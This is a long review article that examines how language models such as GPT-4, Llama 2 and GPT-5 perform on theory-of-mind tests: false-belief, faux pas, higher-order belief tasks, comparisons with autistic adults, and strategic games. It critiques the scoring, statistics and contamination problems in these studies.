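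Ullman also argues that even if later models pass every variation, one could still deny that they have theory of mind while using the same tests on children. People judge minds partly by how behaviour comes about, and children learn from far less language than models do. This argument resembles the claim that autistic people who pass false-belief tasks must have "hacked out" the answer, and shares its weakness unless there is independent evidence about how the answers arise. Some researchers now look for that evidence inside the models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), for instance, traces part of one model's success to components that also respond to out-of-date photographs.

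### From looking to knowing

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which models go wrong with transparent containers. They changed 14 such stories a few words at a time, with each change supplying one inference that the model might be missing. In one story, a transparent container of ice cream is labeled "jam". Anna finds the container and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. GPT-4 scored about 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was systematically following the label.

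Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" left GPT-4's score at 20%, as did adding that anyone could see inside. Adding that Anna looked at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and adding that she looked and recognised what was inside raised it to 90%.

This last change also made the story longer and mentioned Anna's state of mind, so Pi and colleagues checked whether either explained the improvement. GPT-4 scored 27% when Anna recognised what the label said and 56% when she visualised what was inside. Both helped a little, but neither accounts for the rise to 90%. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with the most helpful wording, so it was probably missing other steps as well.

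These results only partly support Keller and Eisenmann's view that many of the errors come from limited knowledge of the physical world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag, and not from a failure to represent beliefs. Once the story said that Anna had recognised the ice cream, GPT-4 could use her knowledge, and not the label, to work out what she liked. But spelling out the physical facts about the container did not help. GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at something will know what it is, which takes knowledge of both everyday situations and minds. Pi and colleagues call such inferences "arguably crucial parts" of theory of mind. They conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but was less robust than a person.

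People are also less robust to these alterations than Ullman assumed. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave them to 757 people, who failed on half of them. Perhaps they expected the usual plot and missed the detail that changed it, or overlooked the physical facts. Nobody would conclude that these adults lack a theory of mind, so the same errors alone cannot establish that a model lacks one.

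### Five tests and three models

The alterations were a side experiment in a much larger comparison. Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which Meta had made available for anyone to download. They ran each test 15 times on each model, in a new chat each time. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all, and another 1,657 took part in follow-up experiments. The participants were native English speakers aged 18 to 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. The study had no autistic comparison group.

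The false-belief test used the Sally-Anne plot. In the irony test, respondents had to judge whether a speaker meant a remark literally. In the hinting test, they had to explain what an indirect remark meant and what the speaker wanted somebody to do. The study also used the Strange Stories and a faux pas test. The table compares each model's results with those of the human participants.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (largest version) |
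|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near-perfect, as were people | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Irony | Better than people | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better than people | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better than people | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse than people | Much worse, near zero | Better |

GPT-4's advantage was clear on the Strange Stories but only just statistically significant on irony and hinting. GPT-4 got almost everything right on hinting in this study, but *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which it scored about 67%.

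The faux pas results in the last row differ from the others. GPT-4 did worse than people on faux pas but better on three other tests, while Llama 2, the weakest model on the other tests, did best on faux pas. Strachan and colleagues therefore ran further experiments to explain the faux pas scores.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

Baron-Cohen and colleagues published this version of the faux pas test in 1999 to study autistic children. In one of the stories, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The respondent has to say whether anyone said something they should not have, what it was, and whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer to the last question is "no" in every story, and Strachan and colleagues scored only that question in their main analysis.

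GPT-4 recognised that somebody like Jill would be hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew, it usually answered that the story did not include this information. Only 2 of 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker knew.

The researchers considered three explanations for GPT-4's non-committal answers. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might have generated several possibilities without being able to rank them. Or it might have inferred that the speaker probably did not know, but avoided committing to that answer because the story never said so outright. To decide between these, they asked the models whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

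This is not conclusive, because "more likely that they didn't know" was the correct answer to every story, so a model that always attributed ignorance would have got full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one story, Michael, who was awkward at school and spent his time writing poetry, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes the boy isn't there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which implies that she has recognised him.

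GPT-4's answers changed with the endings. It was more likely than in the neutral version to say that Amanda did not know who Michael was if the ending had her insult the boy, and more likely to say that she did know if the ending had her ask about his poetry. It was also much more likely than people to say that it could not tell. It gave that answer 42 times out of 90 in the neutral version, compared with 28 out of 303 for the human participants. Even when the remark implied that Amanda knew, GPT-4 gave that answer 17 times out of 90, while none of the 298 people did.

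GPT-4 at first scored low on a faux pas test from autism research, even though it could work out what the speaker knew and did so when the researchers changed the question. The usual deficit account would have misread the low score as an inability to do this. The original scoring hid the ability because it gave no credit either for answering that the speaker knew or for answering that the story leaves this open. More generous marking would not have revealed it either. Holl-Etten and colleagues note that GPT's scores rose only marginally when the researchers gave credit for uncertain answers.

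Some human participants lost marks for equally sensible reasons. When asked whether anyone had said something they should not have, a few answered that the speaker had done nothing wrong because he had forgotten. Under the original rules, a participant who gives this answer fails the whole story, despite understanding what the test is meant to measure.

The same question arises when an autistic person gets a low score. The person may have failed to infer what Lisa knew, or may have inferred it but been reluctant to state as fact something the story leaves unstated. Strachan and colleagues did not test autistic people, so their results cannot show how often the second explanation applies or whether autistic people who hesitate do so for the same reason as GPT-4. But anyone interpreting a low faux pas score as a difficulty with mentalizing should first ask the faux pas question in both forms.

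The researchers suspect that GPT-4 hedged because its later training discouraged it from making things up. They could not inspect that training to confirm this, but Holl-Etten and colleagues found similar behaviour with a longer version of the faux pas test. In pilot runs, the GPT models tended to offer several possible answers, so the team wrote prompts to discourage this. GPT-4 then came close to the accuracy of non-autistic adults, although up to 42% of its responses across the team's tests still included words such as "maybe".

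Hedging can still be a limitation. People infer what others know to decide what to say or do next, and a friend who always replied that there was not enough information would be little help to Jill. Strachan and colleagues therefore distinguish between competence, which GPT-4 seemed to have, and performance under uncertainty, which differed from people's.

### Llama 2's high score

The results from the same six stories explain why Llama 2 beat the human participants. Llama 2 was more likely to say that Amanda did not know who Michael was in the version where she insulted the boy than in the neutral version. But its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral version and the one where she asked about his poetry. It strongly tended to say that the speaker did not know, which was always the right answer in the original test.

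Llama 2 also answered in every case that somebody had made an offensive remark, even when Amanda had only asked where the bar was. About 19% of people gave that answer for the neutral version, as did GPT-4 about 15% of the time. Llama 2's score of nearly 100% therefore came mostly from a pattern of answering that happened to match the answer key. If the researchers had stopped after the first round, they would have ranked the three models on this test in almost the reverse of the correct order.

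### Beliefs about beliefs

The tests so far mostly require the respondent to track what one character thinks. Adults often have to make nested inferences, such as what Anna thinks Ben wants Carla to believe. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested such inferences in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, using seven new stories of about 200 words each. Each story came with 20 statements to judge true or false, ten about mental states and ten about facts. The two sets had matching levels of complexity so that the researchers could separate trouble with mental states from trouble with long sentences.

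Street and colleagues count the person making the inference as the first level, so they call an ordinary Sally-Anne question second-order, while most psychologists call it first-order. Their statements ranged from second to sixth order. They collected 29,259 responses from adults in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

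GPT-4 did about as well as the adults across all orders, and better than them on sixth-order statements. Flan-PaLM did slightly worse than the adults overall, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. LaMDA answered "true" to every statement and scored exactly 50%, because half of them were false. If most had been true, LaMDA would have seemed to do well, much as Llama 2 did on faux pas.

Street and colleagues took the majority's answer to each statement as the human answer, so the human score in this comparison was not that of a typical person. The human answer counts as correct if 60% of people get a statement right, but as wrong if only 45% do. This raises the human score on easier statements and lowers it on those that most people get wrong, which may have exaggerated GPT-4's lead if most people got many of the sixth-order statements wrong. Holl-Etten and colleagues also cite less favourable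 studies, in which GPT-4 got only about 59% to 63% on higher-order false-belief tasks. Their paper came out in January 2026, but its newest data are from January 2024, so it describes models that are now several generations old.

### Familiar stories in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test it is given. Theory-of-mind tests are especially prone to this because psychologists have published them for decades. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that most tests for language models use only text, which makes contamination and shortcuts more likely.

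The obvious remedy is to write new stories. A research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote his original 40 in August 2021, before the models' training cutoff. Street and colleagues also wrote their stories by hand. Keller and Eisenmann repeat the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests that Strachan and colleagues used, but they do not mention that Strachan and colleagues added new stories to each of those tests. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the old ones, so it had not simply memorised the wording.

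A model that passes a newly written false-belief test could still have learned the plot. In a Sally-Anne story, someone always leaves, an object is moved, and the person who left is wrong about where it is. Changing the marble to a cat does not change that pattern. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes new stories a weak check for false-belief and faux pas tests. New stories are a much better check for hinting and the Strange Stories, where respondents have to write an explanation. For false-belief tests, Kosinski's true-belief stories are a better check because they keep the wording but give the character a correct belief.

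A better test helps only for a while once it is published, because developers can then train models on it. Ullman declined to release a systematic set of alterations for this reason, and apologised in a footnote for probably having made things harder for later researchers anyway. Three years later, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) had to write new stories based on Ullman's principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, since newer models might have been trained on the originals.

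### Static tests in 2026

In a static test, a model reads a finished story and answers questions about it, whereas in a game it has to respond to another player. The ordinary false-belief story became saturated in 2023, meaning that nearly everyone got close to full marks, and even Llama 2 was almost perfect. In *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of many kinds of social stories, GPT-4 beat people on false-belief questions but scored about 11 percentage points below them overall. The irony, hinting and Strange Stories tests still separated GPT-4 from weaker models, but GPT-4 no longer scored below people on them.

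Language models have also become better at altered stories. De Haan and colleagues gave psychological tests, along with their new versions of Ullman's alterations, to models including GPT-5 and Claude, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models handled changes to the wording and the stories consistently better. The researchers think the extra steps help a model find the right answer more reliably but do not give it a new way of thinking about minds. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 freely downloadable models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models responded more to what the characters in a story knew.

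Models still score well below the maximum on some newer tests because these ask for more than a final answer. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob did not see the move, so he should think that Alice also believes the ball is in the box.

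*OmniToM* uses 895 stories from *ToMBench*. In the first part, a model has to list the relevant facts of a story and what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The researchers compare this list with a reference list and calculate a score called F₁:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's items that match the reference list, and R is the share of the reference list that the model found. A model therefore cannot score well by listing as many beliefs as possible or by listing only the likeliest one. In the second part, the model receives the beliefs and must classify them, for example by whether they are true and whether other characters share them.

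Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the first part, scoring about 62%, compared with about 81% on ordinary questions about the same stories. Models were better at listing what had happened than what each character believed about it. In the second part, they had particular trouble judging who had access to which information, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 75%. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about something that had happened while that character was away. The models' rankings also differed between the two kinds of test. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, came second out of nine at listing beliefs and last at answering questions.

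The exact scores are less reliable than this pattern. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only about 73% when the researchers compared its lists with human ones. GPT-5 decided whether two statements matched. When the researchers replaced it with a version of Llama, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the order of the models barely changed. Gemini's score of 62% therefore does not mean that it missed 38% of what the characters believed. The main results also compare the models only with one another, so they do not show whether people would do better at such an unusual task.

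Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the most recent in these studies, and may well do better. For now, a high score on an ordinary false-belief story is little help in telling how one current model differs from another, or from a person. A test is more informative if it includes true-belief versions, varies the correct answer and covers what every character knows, including the one who moved the ball.

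## ChatGPT compared with autistic and non-autistic adults in L'Aquila, 2024

Unlike Strachan and colleagues, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT directly with autistic people. For *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, they gave two tests to autistic adults, non-autistic adults and ChatGPT. They concluded that ChatGPT's accuracy was "halfway between" that of the two human groups, and that its style of answering seemed similar to that of autistic people.

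The autistic group had 51 adults, with an average age of 22 and an average IQ of about 100. All had a level 1 diagnosis, the level with the lowest support needs, and the researchers excluded anyone with an intellectual disability or speech disorder. The autistic participants took both tests, while a different group of 54 non-autistic adults took each test.

One test was an Italian adaptation of the Strange Stories, with 13 stories. After each story, respondents said whether a character's statement was true and why the character had made it. They earned a point only if both answers were right. The other test described 58 emotional situations, and respondents said what the main character felt in each.

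The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in Italian, in early 2024. Both models answered the emotion test so imprecisely that the researchers followed up every story with a request to be as precise as possible about the emotion, and scored only the answer to that request. The human participants got no such prompt, so the conditions favoured the models.

| Test | Autistic average | Non-autistic average | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
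|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (out of 13) | 9.45 (72.7%) | 11.52 (88.6%) | 11 (84.6%) | 13 (100%) |
| Emotions (out of 58) | 35.24 (60.8%) | 40.15 (69.2%) | 31 (53.4%) | 38 (65.5%) |

"Halfway between" describes only two of these four results. GPT-4 beat both averages on the stories, and GPT-3.5 fell below both on the emotions.

### No significant difference

To compare a model with a group, the researchers treated the group's average as a fixed success rate and calculated how often a respondent with that rate would get a score at least as unusual as the model's. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. GPT-4's emotion score did not differ significantly from the non-autistic average (p = 0.57) or the autistic average (p = 0.50).

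This does not show that GPT-4 resembled either group, because 58 questions are too few to tell. The standard error of a success rate r measured on n questions is:

SE = √(r(1 − r) / n)

With r = 0.655 and n = 58, the standard error is about 0.062. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors in each direction, so GPT-4's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 53% and 78%. Both group averages lie well inside that range. Any score from 34 to 42 would not have differed significantly from either group. Those scores include 35 and 40, the two group averages rounded to whole numbers, so the test could not have distinguished an average autistic respondent from an average non-autistic one.

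The paper's other comparisons show why "no significant difference" cannot mean "the same". On the emotion test, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from GPT-4, and GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the non-autistic average, but GPT-3.5 differed significantly from that average. This mistake is common. For example, Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language models for autism* that a later model "matches" human experts at marking people's answers to such tests because they found no significant difference between the two.

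The researchers also ran each model through each test only once, so their p-values account for luck on the questions but not for variation between runs or between models. Repeating the test with GPT-4 would show how much its answers vary, but it would be like testing one person many times instead of a sample of people, so it would not show what language models in general are like.

The averages also don't show how much the human groups overlap. The paper reports the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which here counts the pairs in which an autistic participant outscored a non-autistic one, with ties counting as half. U was 737 for the stories and 931 for the emotions, or about 27% and 34% of the 2,754 possible pairs (51 × 54). GPT-4's emotion score was about 0.3 standard deviations above the autistic average and about 0.3 below the non-autistic average, so it would have been ordinary in either group.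 Even GPT-3.5's significantly lower score was not very unusual, since about one non-autistic adult in nine would do as badly if scores follow a bell curve.

### Which emotions the models got wrong

The two human groups differed significantly on only one emotion, embarrassment, where the autistic participants averaged 5.2 out of 12 and the non-autistic participants 8.1. This difference accounts for more than half of the gap between their total scores. GPT-4 did significantly better than the autistic group on embarrassment, where the models should also have struggled if they handled emotions as the autistic participants did.

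Both models struggled with sadness and anger, on which the human groups hardly differed. Both groups averaged 6.31 out of 10 on sadness. On anger, the non-autistic group averaged 5.31 and the autistic group 4.92, while the reported p-values correspond to 2 correct answers out of 10 for each model. Attanasio and colleagues note that the models' anger scores came close to differing significantly from the non-autistic average (p = 0.053) but not from the autistic one (p = 0.11). But the models scored far below both averages, so the difference between the p-values is hardly evidence that they resembled one group more than the other.

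The researchers suggested that training gives models a preference for positive sentiment, which is a more plausible explanation than a resemblance to autism. Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe had found a similar tendency in GPT-3.5 in *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (2023). They sent it about 20,000 opening messages from a collection of emotional conversations and used a program to classify the replies. The program labelled 58% of the replies to angry messages as joyful, but this figure is approximate because the program was right only about 78% of the time when they checked it.

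### The kitten story

GPT-3.5 missed two of the 13 stories. In one, Ms Rossi tells Giuseppe that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody buys them. The expected answer is that this is untrue and that she is trying to persuade him to take one. GPT-3.5 identified the attempt at persuasion but answered that, without more details, it could not determine whether the statement was true. It added that threatening to drown animals is unethical, and recommended animal shelters and neutering.

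Attanasio and colleagues connect this error with autism because 47% of their autistic participants also failed the story. They suggest that difficulty combining all the information in the story could explain both. But failing was not typical of the autistic participants, since just over half passed. Most of them (61%) also passed the other story GPT-3.5 missed, a double bluff in which a known liar tells his brother where he has hidden a racket.

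An earlier study from the same laboratory weakens the connection further. *Qualitative Differences in Attribution of Mental States to Other People* (Mazza, Pino and colleagues, 2021) used the same 13 stories and reported separate results for the question of whether the character's statement was true. For the persuasion story, all 44 autistic participants answered this question correctly, while 5 of the 63 non-autistic students got it wrong, as GPT-3.5 later did. The 47% who failed in 2024 may therefore have struggled mostly to explain why Ms Rossi said what she did, which is a different error from GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's answer looks more like GPT-4's hedging on the faux pas test, which disappeared when researchers asked which possibility was more likely.

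### Grice's maxims and long answers

The claim about style relies on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. He grouped their expectations under four maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** be truthful, and don't assert things without evidence.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
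- **Manner:** be clear and avoid ambiguity.

Children learn early to recognise violations of Gricean maxims. Okanda, Asada and colleagues (2015) found that Japanese six-year-olds understood every maxim tested (*Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults*).

The maxims can conflict. *Cooperation in Online Conversations* gives the example of someone who is asked where Marc lives and replies, "Somewhere in France." The reply is probably too vague to be useful, but if the speaker doesn't know any more, a more precise answer would violate the maxim of quality. GPT-3.5's reply that it needed more details about Ms Rossi can be read the same way, as putting caution about the truth ahead of giving a useful answer.

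Attanasio and colleagues argue that both models violated the maxims by being repetitive, long-winded and ambiguous, and by drifting off topic. They found something similar in the autistic participants, some of whom added irrelevant details, kept too close to the literal text or gave ambiguous explanations. One autistic participant explained the kitten story with the general remark that some people lie to convince others. Another replied that the evidence made it difficult to reach a correct answer, which is close to what GPT-3.5 wrote. Non-autistic participants usually gave a short, direct explanation.

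The quoted answers do not support the comparison on length, because those from autistic participants are much closer to the non-autistic participant's answer than to ChatGPT's. In English translation, GPT-3.5's reply about the kittens is roughly 170 words long. The four answers quoted from autistic participants are between 5 and 20 words long, and the one from a non-autistic participant is 16. The researchers chose these examples, did not report word counts for the whole sample, and acknowledge that their analysis of style was qualitative.

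Violating the maxims isn't specific to autism either. In *Pragmatic Profiles of Adults with Fragile X Syndrome and Williams Syndrome*, adults with these genetic conditions but no autism diagnosis violated all the maxims to some degree. *Pragmatic failure, mind style and characterisation in fiction about autism* quotes a definition of "infringing" a maxim as breaking it without intending to deceive or to imply anything. The listed causes include nervousness, drunkenness and an imperfect command of the language. The article also argues that readers of two novels are likely to take such infringements as a sign that a character is autistic. A similar association could influence someone reading a chatbot's answers.

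Calling a detail irrelevant is also a judgement. Williams, Wharton and Jagoe (2021), in *Mutual (Mis)understanding*, argue that autistic and non-autistic people may notice different things and therefore disagree about what is relevant, so neither is solely to blame for a misunderstanding. They recorded eight autistic adults talking with familiar partners and with strangers. Understanding was unexpectedly good in every kind of pairing, and conversation flowed better when both speakers were autistic. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a clinician's scoring sheet is not a neutral measure of how well somebody communicates.

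### Post-training as an explanation of style

Post-training favours helpful and cautious answers, which explains ChatGPT's style more directly. Advice about animal shelters may be irrelevant in a psychological test, but a cautious assistant might offer it to someone who mentions drowning kittens.

Holl-Etten and colleagues provide the best figures on hedging, from a story comprehension test in which respondents explain why a character said or did something. About 30% of GPT-4's answers contained a word such as "maybe", compared with roughly 6% of answers from non-autistic adults and adolescents in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 hedged in about 14% of its English answers and 50% of its German ones. If the hedging reflected a stable way of thinking about other people, it probably wouldn't vary so much with the language of the question.

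The researchers could not tell whether the hedging reflected real uncertainty or a habit acquired in training. They also had no figures on how often autistic people hedge. Post-training is therefore the more likely explanation of the models' style, but nobody in these studies tested this by comparing the same network before and after post-training. Attanasio and colleagues may still be right about how some answers strike a clinician, but the likeness they describe is much weaker evidence that similar processes produced those answers.

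### Different tests, different resemblances

Holl-Etten and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy with figures from earlier studies of people. In November 2023, they ran each test ten times in each language. In the Social Stories Questionnaire, shown in the table, respondents try to spot remarks that could upset someone.

| Test | GPT-3.5 (English / German) | GPT-4 (English / German) | Non-autistic adults | Another comparison group |
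|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84% / 80% | 92% / 92% | 95% | 89% (adults with autistic traits but no diagnosis) |
| Social Stories Questionnaire | 20% / 28% | 63% / 67% | 60% (men), 70% (women) | 50% (men with Asperger syndrome) |
| Story comprehension | 56% / 56% | 64% / 89% | 64% | 50% (non-autistic adolescents) |

The group a model seems to resemble depends on the test and the language. GPT-3.5 did far worse than the men with Asperger syndrome on the Social Stories Questionnaire, but better than the non-autistic adolescents on story comprehension. GPT-4 matched non-autistic adults on story comprehension in English and beat them by 25 points in German. Its total on the Social Stories Questionnaire was respectable, but it found only three or four of the ten subtle remarks, compared with nearly all of the ten blatant ones.

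The human figures come from several separate studies, one of which included only 18 men with Asperger syndrome. The prompts also helped the models by discouraging hedging. The results are useful for judging what the two models could do in 2023, but not for placing either model on a scale from autistic to non-autistic.

### A children's screening test given to models

Yakura (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, gave six models a Japanese test designed to distinguish children with Asperger syndrome from children with similar outward behaviour, such as those with ADHD. It is a screening test, used to identify people who may need a full assessment. It has five questions about metaphors and five about sarcasm. Children who do well on metaphors but badly on sarcasm fit the pattern the test is meant to detect.

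GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored four out of five on metaphors and one out of five on sarcasm. In one sarcasm question, an old lady enters a completely overgrown garden and says how beautiful it is. The respondent has to choose what she really thinks of the garden. The right answer is "messy", but both models chose "lovely". A sample of 199 children aged 8 to 10 without intellectual disability had averaged 4.1 on metaphors and 3.3 on sarcasm. Another sample, of 66 children with Asperger syndrome, had averaged 1.8 on sarcasm.

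Each question had five options, so guessing would also get one out of five right on average. The two models did not get the same sarcasm question right. With so few questions, one more correct answer would have put either model above the average for the children with Asperger syndrome. Yakura ran no statistical tests and warned that a model's behaviour may not mirror human neurology. The pattern did not appear in other tests. GPT-4 did slightly better than people on the irony test used by Strachan and colleagues, and in L'Aquila it answered all 13 stories correctly, including those about irony and sarcasm.

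Yakura suggests that post-training might contribute to the problem, because training a model to avoid biased answers could also discourage it from inferring subjective opinions. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a model could produce the pattern the test looks for through a cause that doesn't apply to children.

### Autism questionnaires given to models

Schaaff and colleagues had ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, describe itself by answering the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a questionnaire of 50 statements about habits and preferences. Higher scores indicate more autistic traits, and researchers commonly use 26 or 32 as a threshold for further assessment. ChatGPT scored 19. The comparison samples averaged 17.8 for men, 15.4 for women and 35.8 for autistic people. ChatGPT often replied in free text instead of choosing an option, so three people had to decide which option each reply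 matched best.

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, gave the AQ to four smaller models, and none reached the threshold. They treat this as evidence against the association between AI and autism, and name Attanasio and colleagues among those who have claimed that models are autistic. That overstates the Italian team's claim, which was of partial similarities in accuracy and style. A low AQ score is also no better evidence than a high one, because nobody has shown that the score means the same thing for a program as for a person. Rizvi and colleagues also point out that models tend to give socially desirable answers, and may have learned to distance themselves from autism because their training data present it as shameful.

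Later results varied far more. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, told several chatbots that they were therapy clients and then gave them questionnaires, including the AQ. Given the AQ statements one at a time, one version of ChatGPT scored 31, a version of Grok 25 and a version of Gemini 38. Another version of Grok scored 40 when given all the statements at once. When given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and gave answers that would indicate good health in a person. Claude repeatedly declined to treat the questions as about its own experience. Khadangi and colleagues describe the scores as "behavioural fingerprints", not diagnoses.

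A model can also fill in the AQ as somebody else. Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, interviewed 26 Italian adults in writing and had two models answer questionnaires on autism and ADHD as each of them. The models came closer to the people's real answers than random responses did, although they had trouble with the AQ's questions about attention to detail. If a model can produce one person's answers in one session and another's in the next, its score depends heavily on the role it is playing. Unlike an autistic person, a text-based chatbot can't draw on experience to answer the AQ statement about noticing small sounds that others miss, because it has never heard anything.

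### A better comparison

A better version of the L'Aquila study would match the autistic and non-autistic groups by sex and language ability, and give everyone both tests. About 70% of the non-autistic participants were women, compared with 22% of the autistic participants. This could account for part of the gap between the groups, because women outscored men by ten points on the Social Stories Questionnaire. Even with these changes, results from adults with fluent speech and average IQs would not represent autistic people in general.

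People and models should get the same instructions and the same number of attempts. The researchers should test many models, each several times, and treat the models as the sample. They should also write new stories, including some in which the obvious answer is wrong. Less structured tasks would help too. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) warns that structured tasks may make models' social reasoning look more robust than it is.

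To show that a model resembles a group, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Distinguishing an emotion score of 60.8% from one of 69.2% requires an interval of about four points in each direction, which by the formula above would take nearly 500 questions instead of the 58 used in L'Aquila. The researchers should also say beforehand which errors they would expect from a model that handles emotions as autistic people do. Based on the L'Aquila results, the obvious prediction is that such a model would have trouble with embarrassment but not with anger.

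To test the claim about style, researchers could count the words and hedges in every answer and ask autistic and non-autistic judges to rate the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. Judges could recognize ChatGPT's answers by their length, so ChatGPT and the human participants should have the same word limit. Giving the same stories to a language model before and after post-training would show how much of the style comes from training it to be an assistant.

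## Language models in games that require predicting another player

The story tests described so far are static, and a respondent who misjudges where Sally will look loses nothing. In ordinary life, people mostly predict what someone will do so that they can decide what to do themselves. A game between two players tests both the prediction and the decision, because a player who predicts the other's move correctly but ignores the prediction can still lose.

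*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to predict others' behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to others "functional" theory of mind. Most theory of mind benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, measure only prediction. This is usually enough for people, because we can expect them to act on their predictions, as when a cyclist sees that a car is about to pull out and brakes. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of a language model, whose answer to a question about another player may have no bearing on its own next move. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this gap between prediction and action the "knowing-doing gap".

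### An opponent who always plays Rock

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how well a model adapted by its regret, the points it missed compared with the best possible play:

regret = Σ (r* − r)

Here r* is the reward for the best move in a round, r is the reward the player got, and Σ means adding up over all rounds. A player who always answers Rock with Paper has no regret, while one who chooses at random averages 0 points a round and so has an average regret of 1 per round.

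The largest basic version of Llama 2 predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round, about the same as random play. Acting on its predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05. Choosing all three moves equally often is sensible against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but not against one who has played Rock fifty times in a row.

Whether the missing ability was theory of mind is less clear. In a later experiment, the researchers told a version of Llama 3 the payoffs and the opponent's next move. Its regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that had to learn everything from experience. If a player knows the opponent will play Rock and still doesn't choose Paper, the error is not in predicting the opponent. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of past rounds.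 The simple program also did well without representing anyone's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what a player does, not by how it does it.

A model can also play well while predicting poorly. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, had a regret of 0.07 against the repetitive opponent but predicted its moves correctly only 64% of the time. A test of prediction alone would have underrated it. This success was also narrow, because its regret rose to 0.91 when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own. These results are a good reason not to infer from a prediction score how a model will behave towards another player, though "broken" is a strong word for benchmarks that may measure prediction well.

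### The inspection game

The models in those experiments were small or old even in 2025. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones against opponents that adapt, and compared them with people. In the first game, the participant plays an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee probably expected. The 67 human participants believed they were playing a person.

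Each game lasted 150 rounds. The researchers ran each model at least 49 times with an ordinary prompt. In at least as many additional runs, they prompted every model except GPT-5 to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Player | Average payoff per round, ordinary prompt | Average payoff per round, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
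| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from people, and all the other combinations did worse. GPT-5's true average could still be as much as 0.57 standard deviations below the human average.

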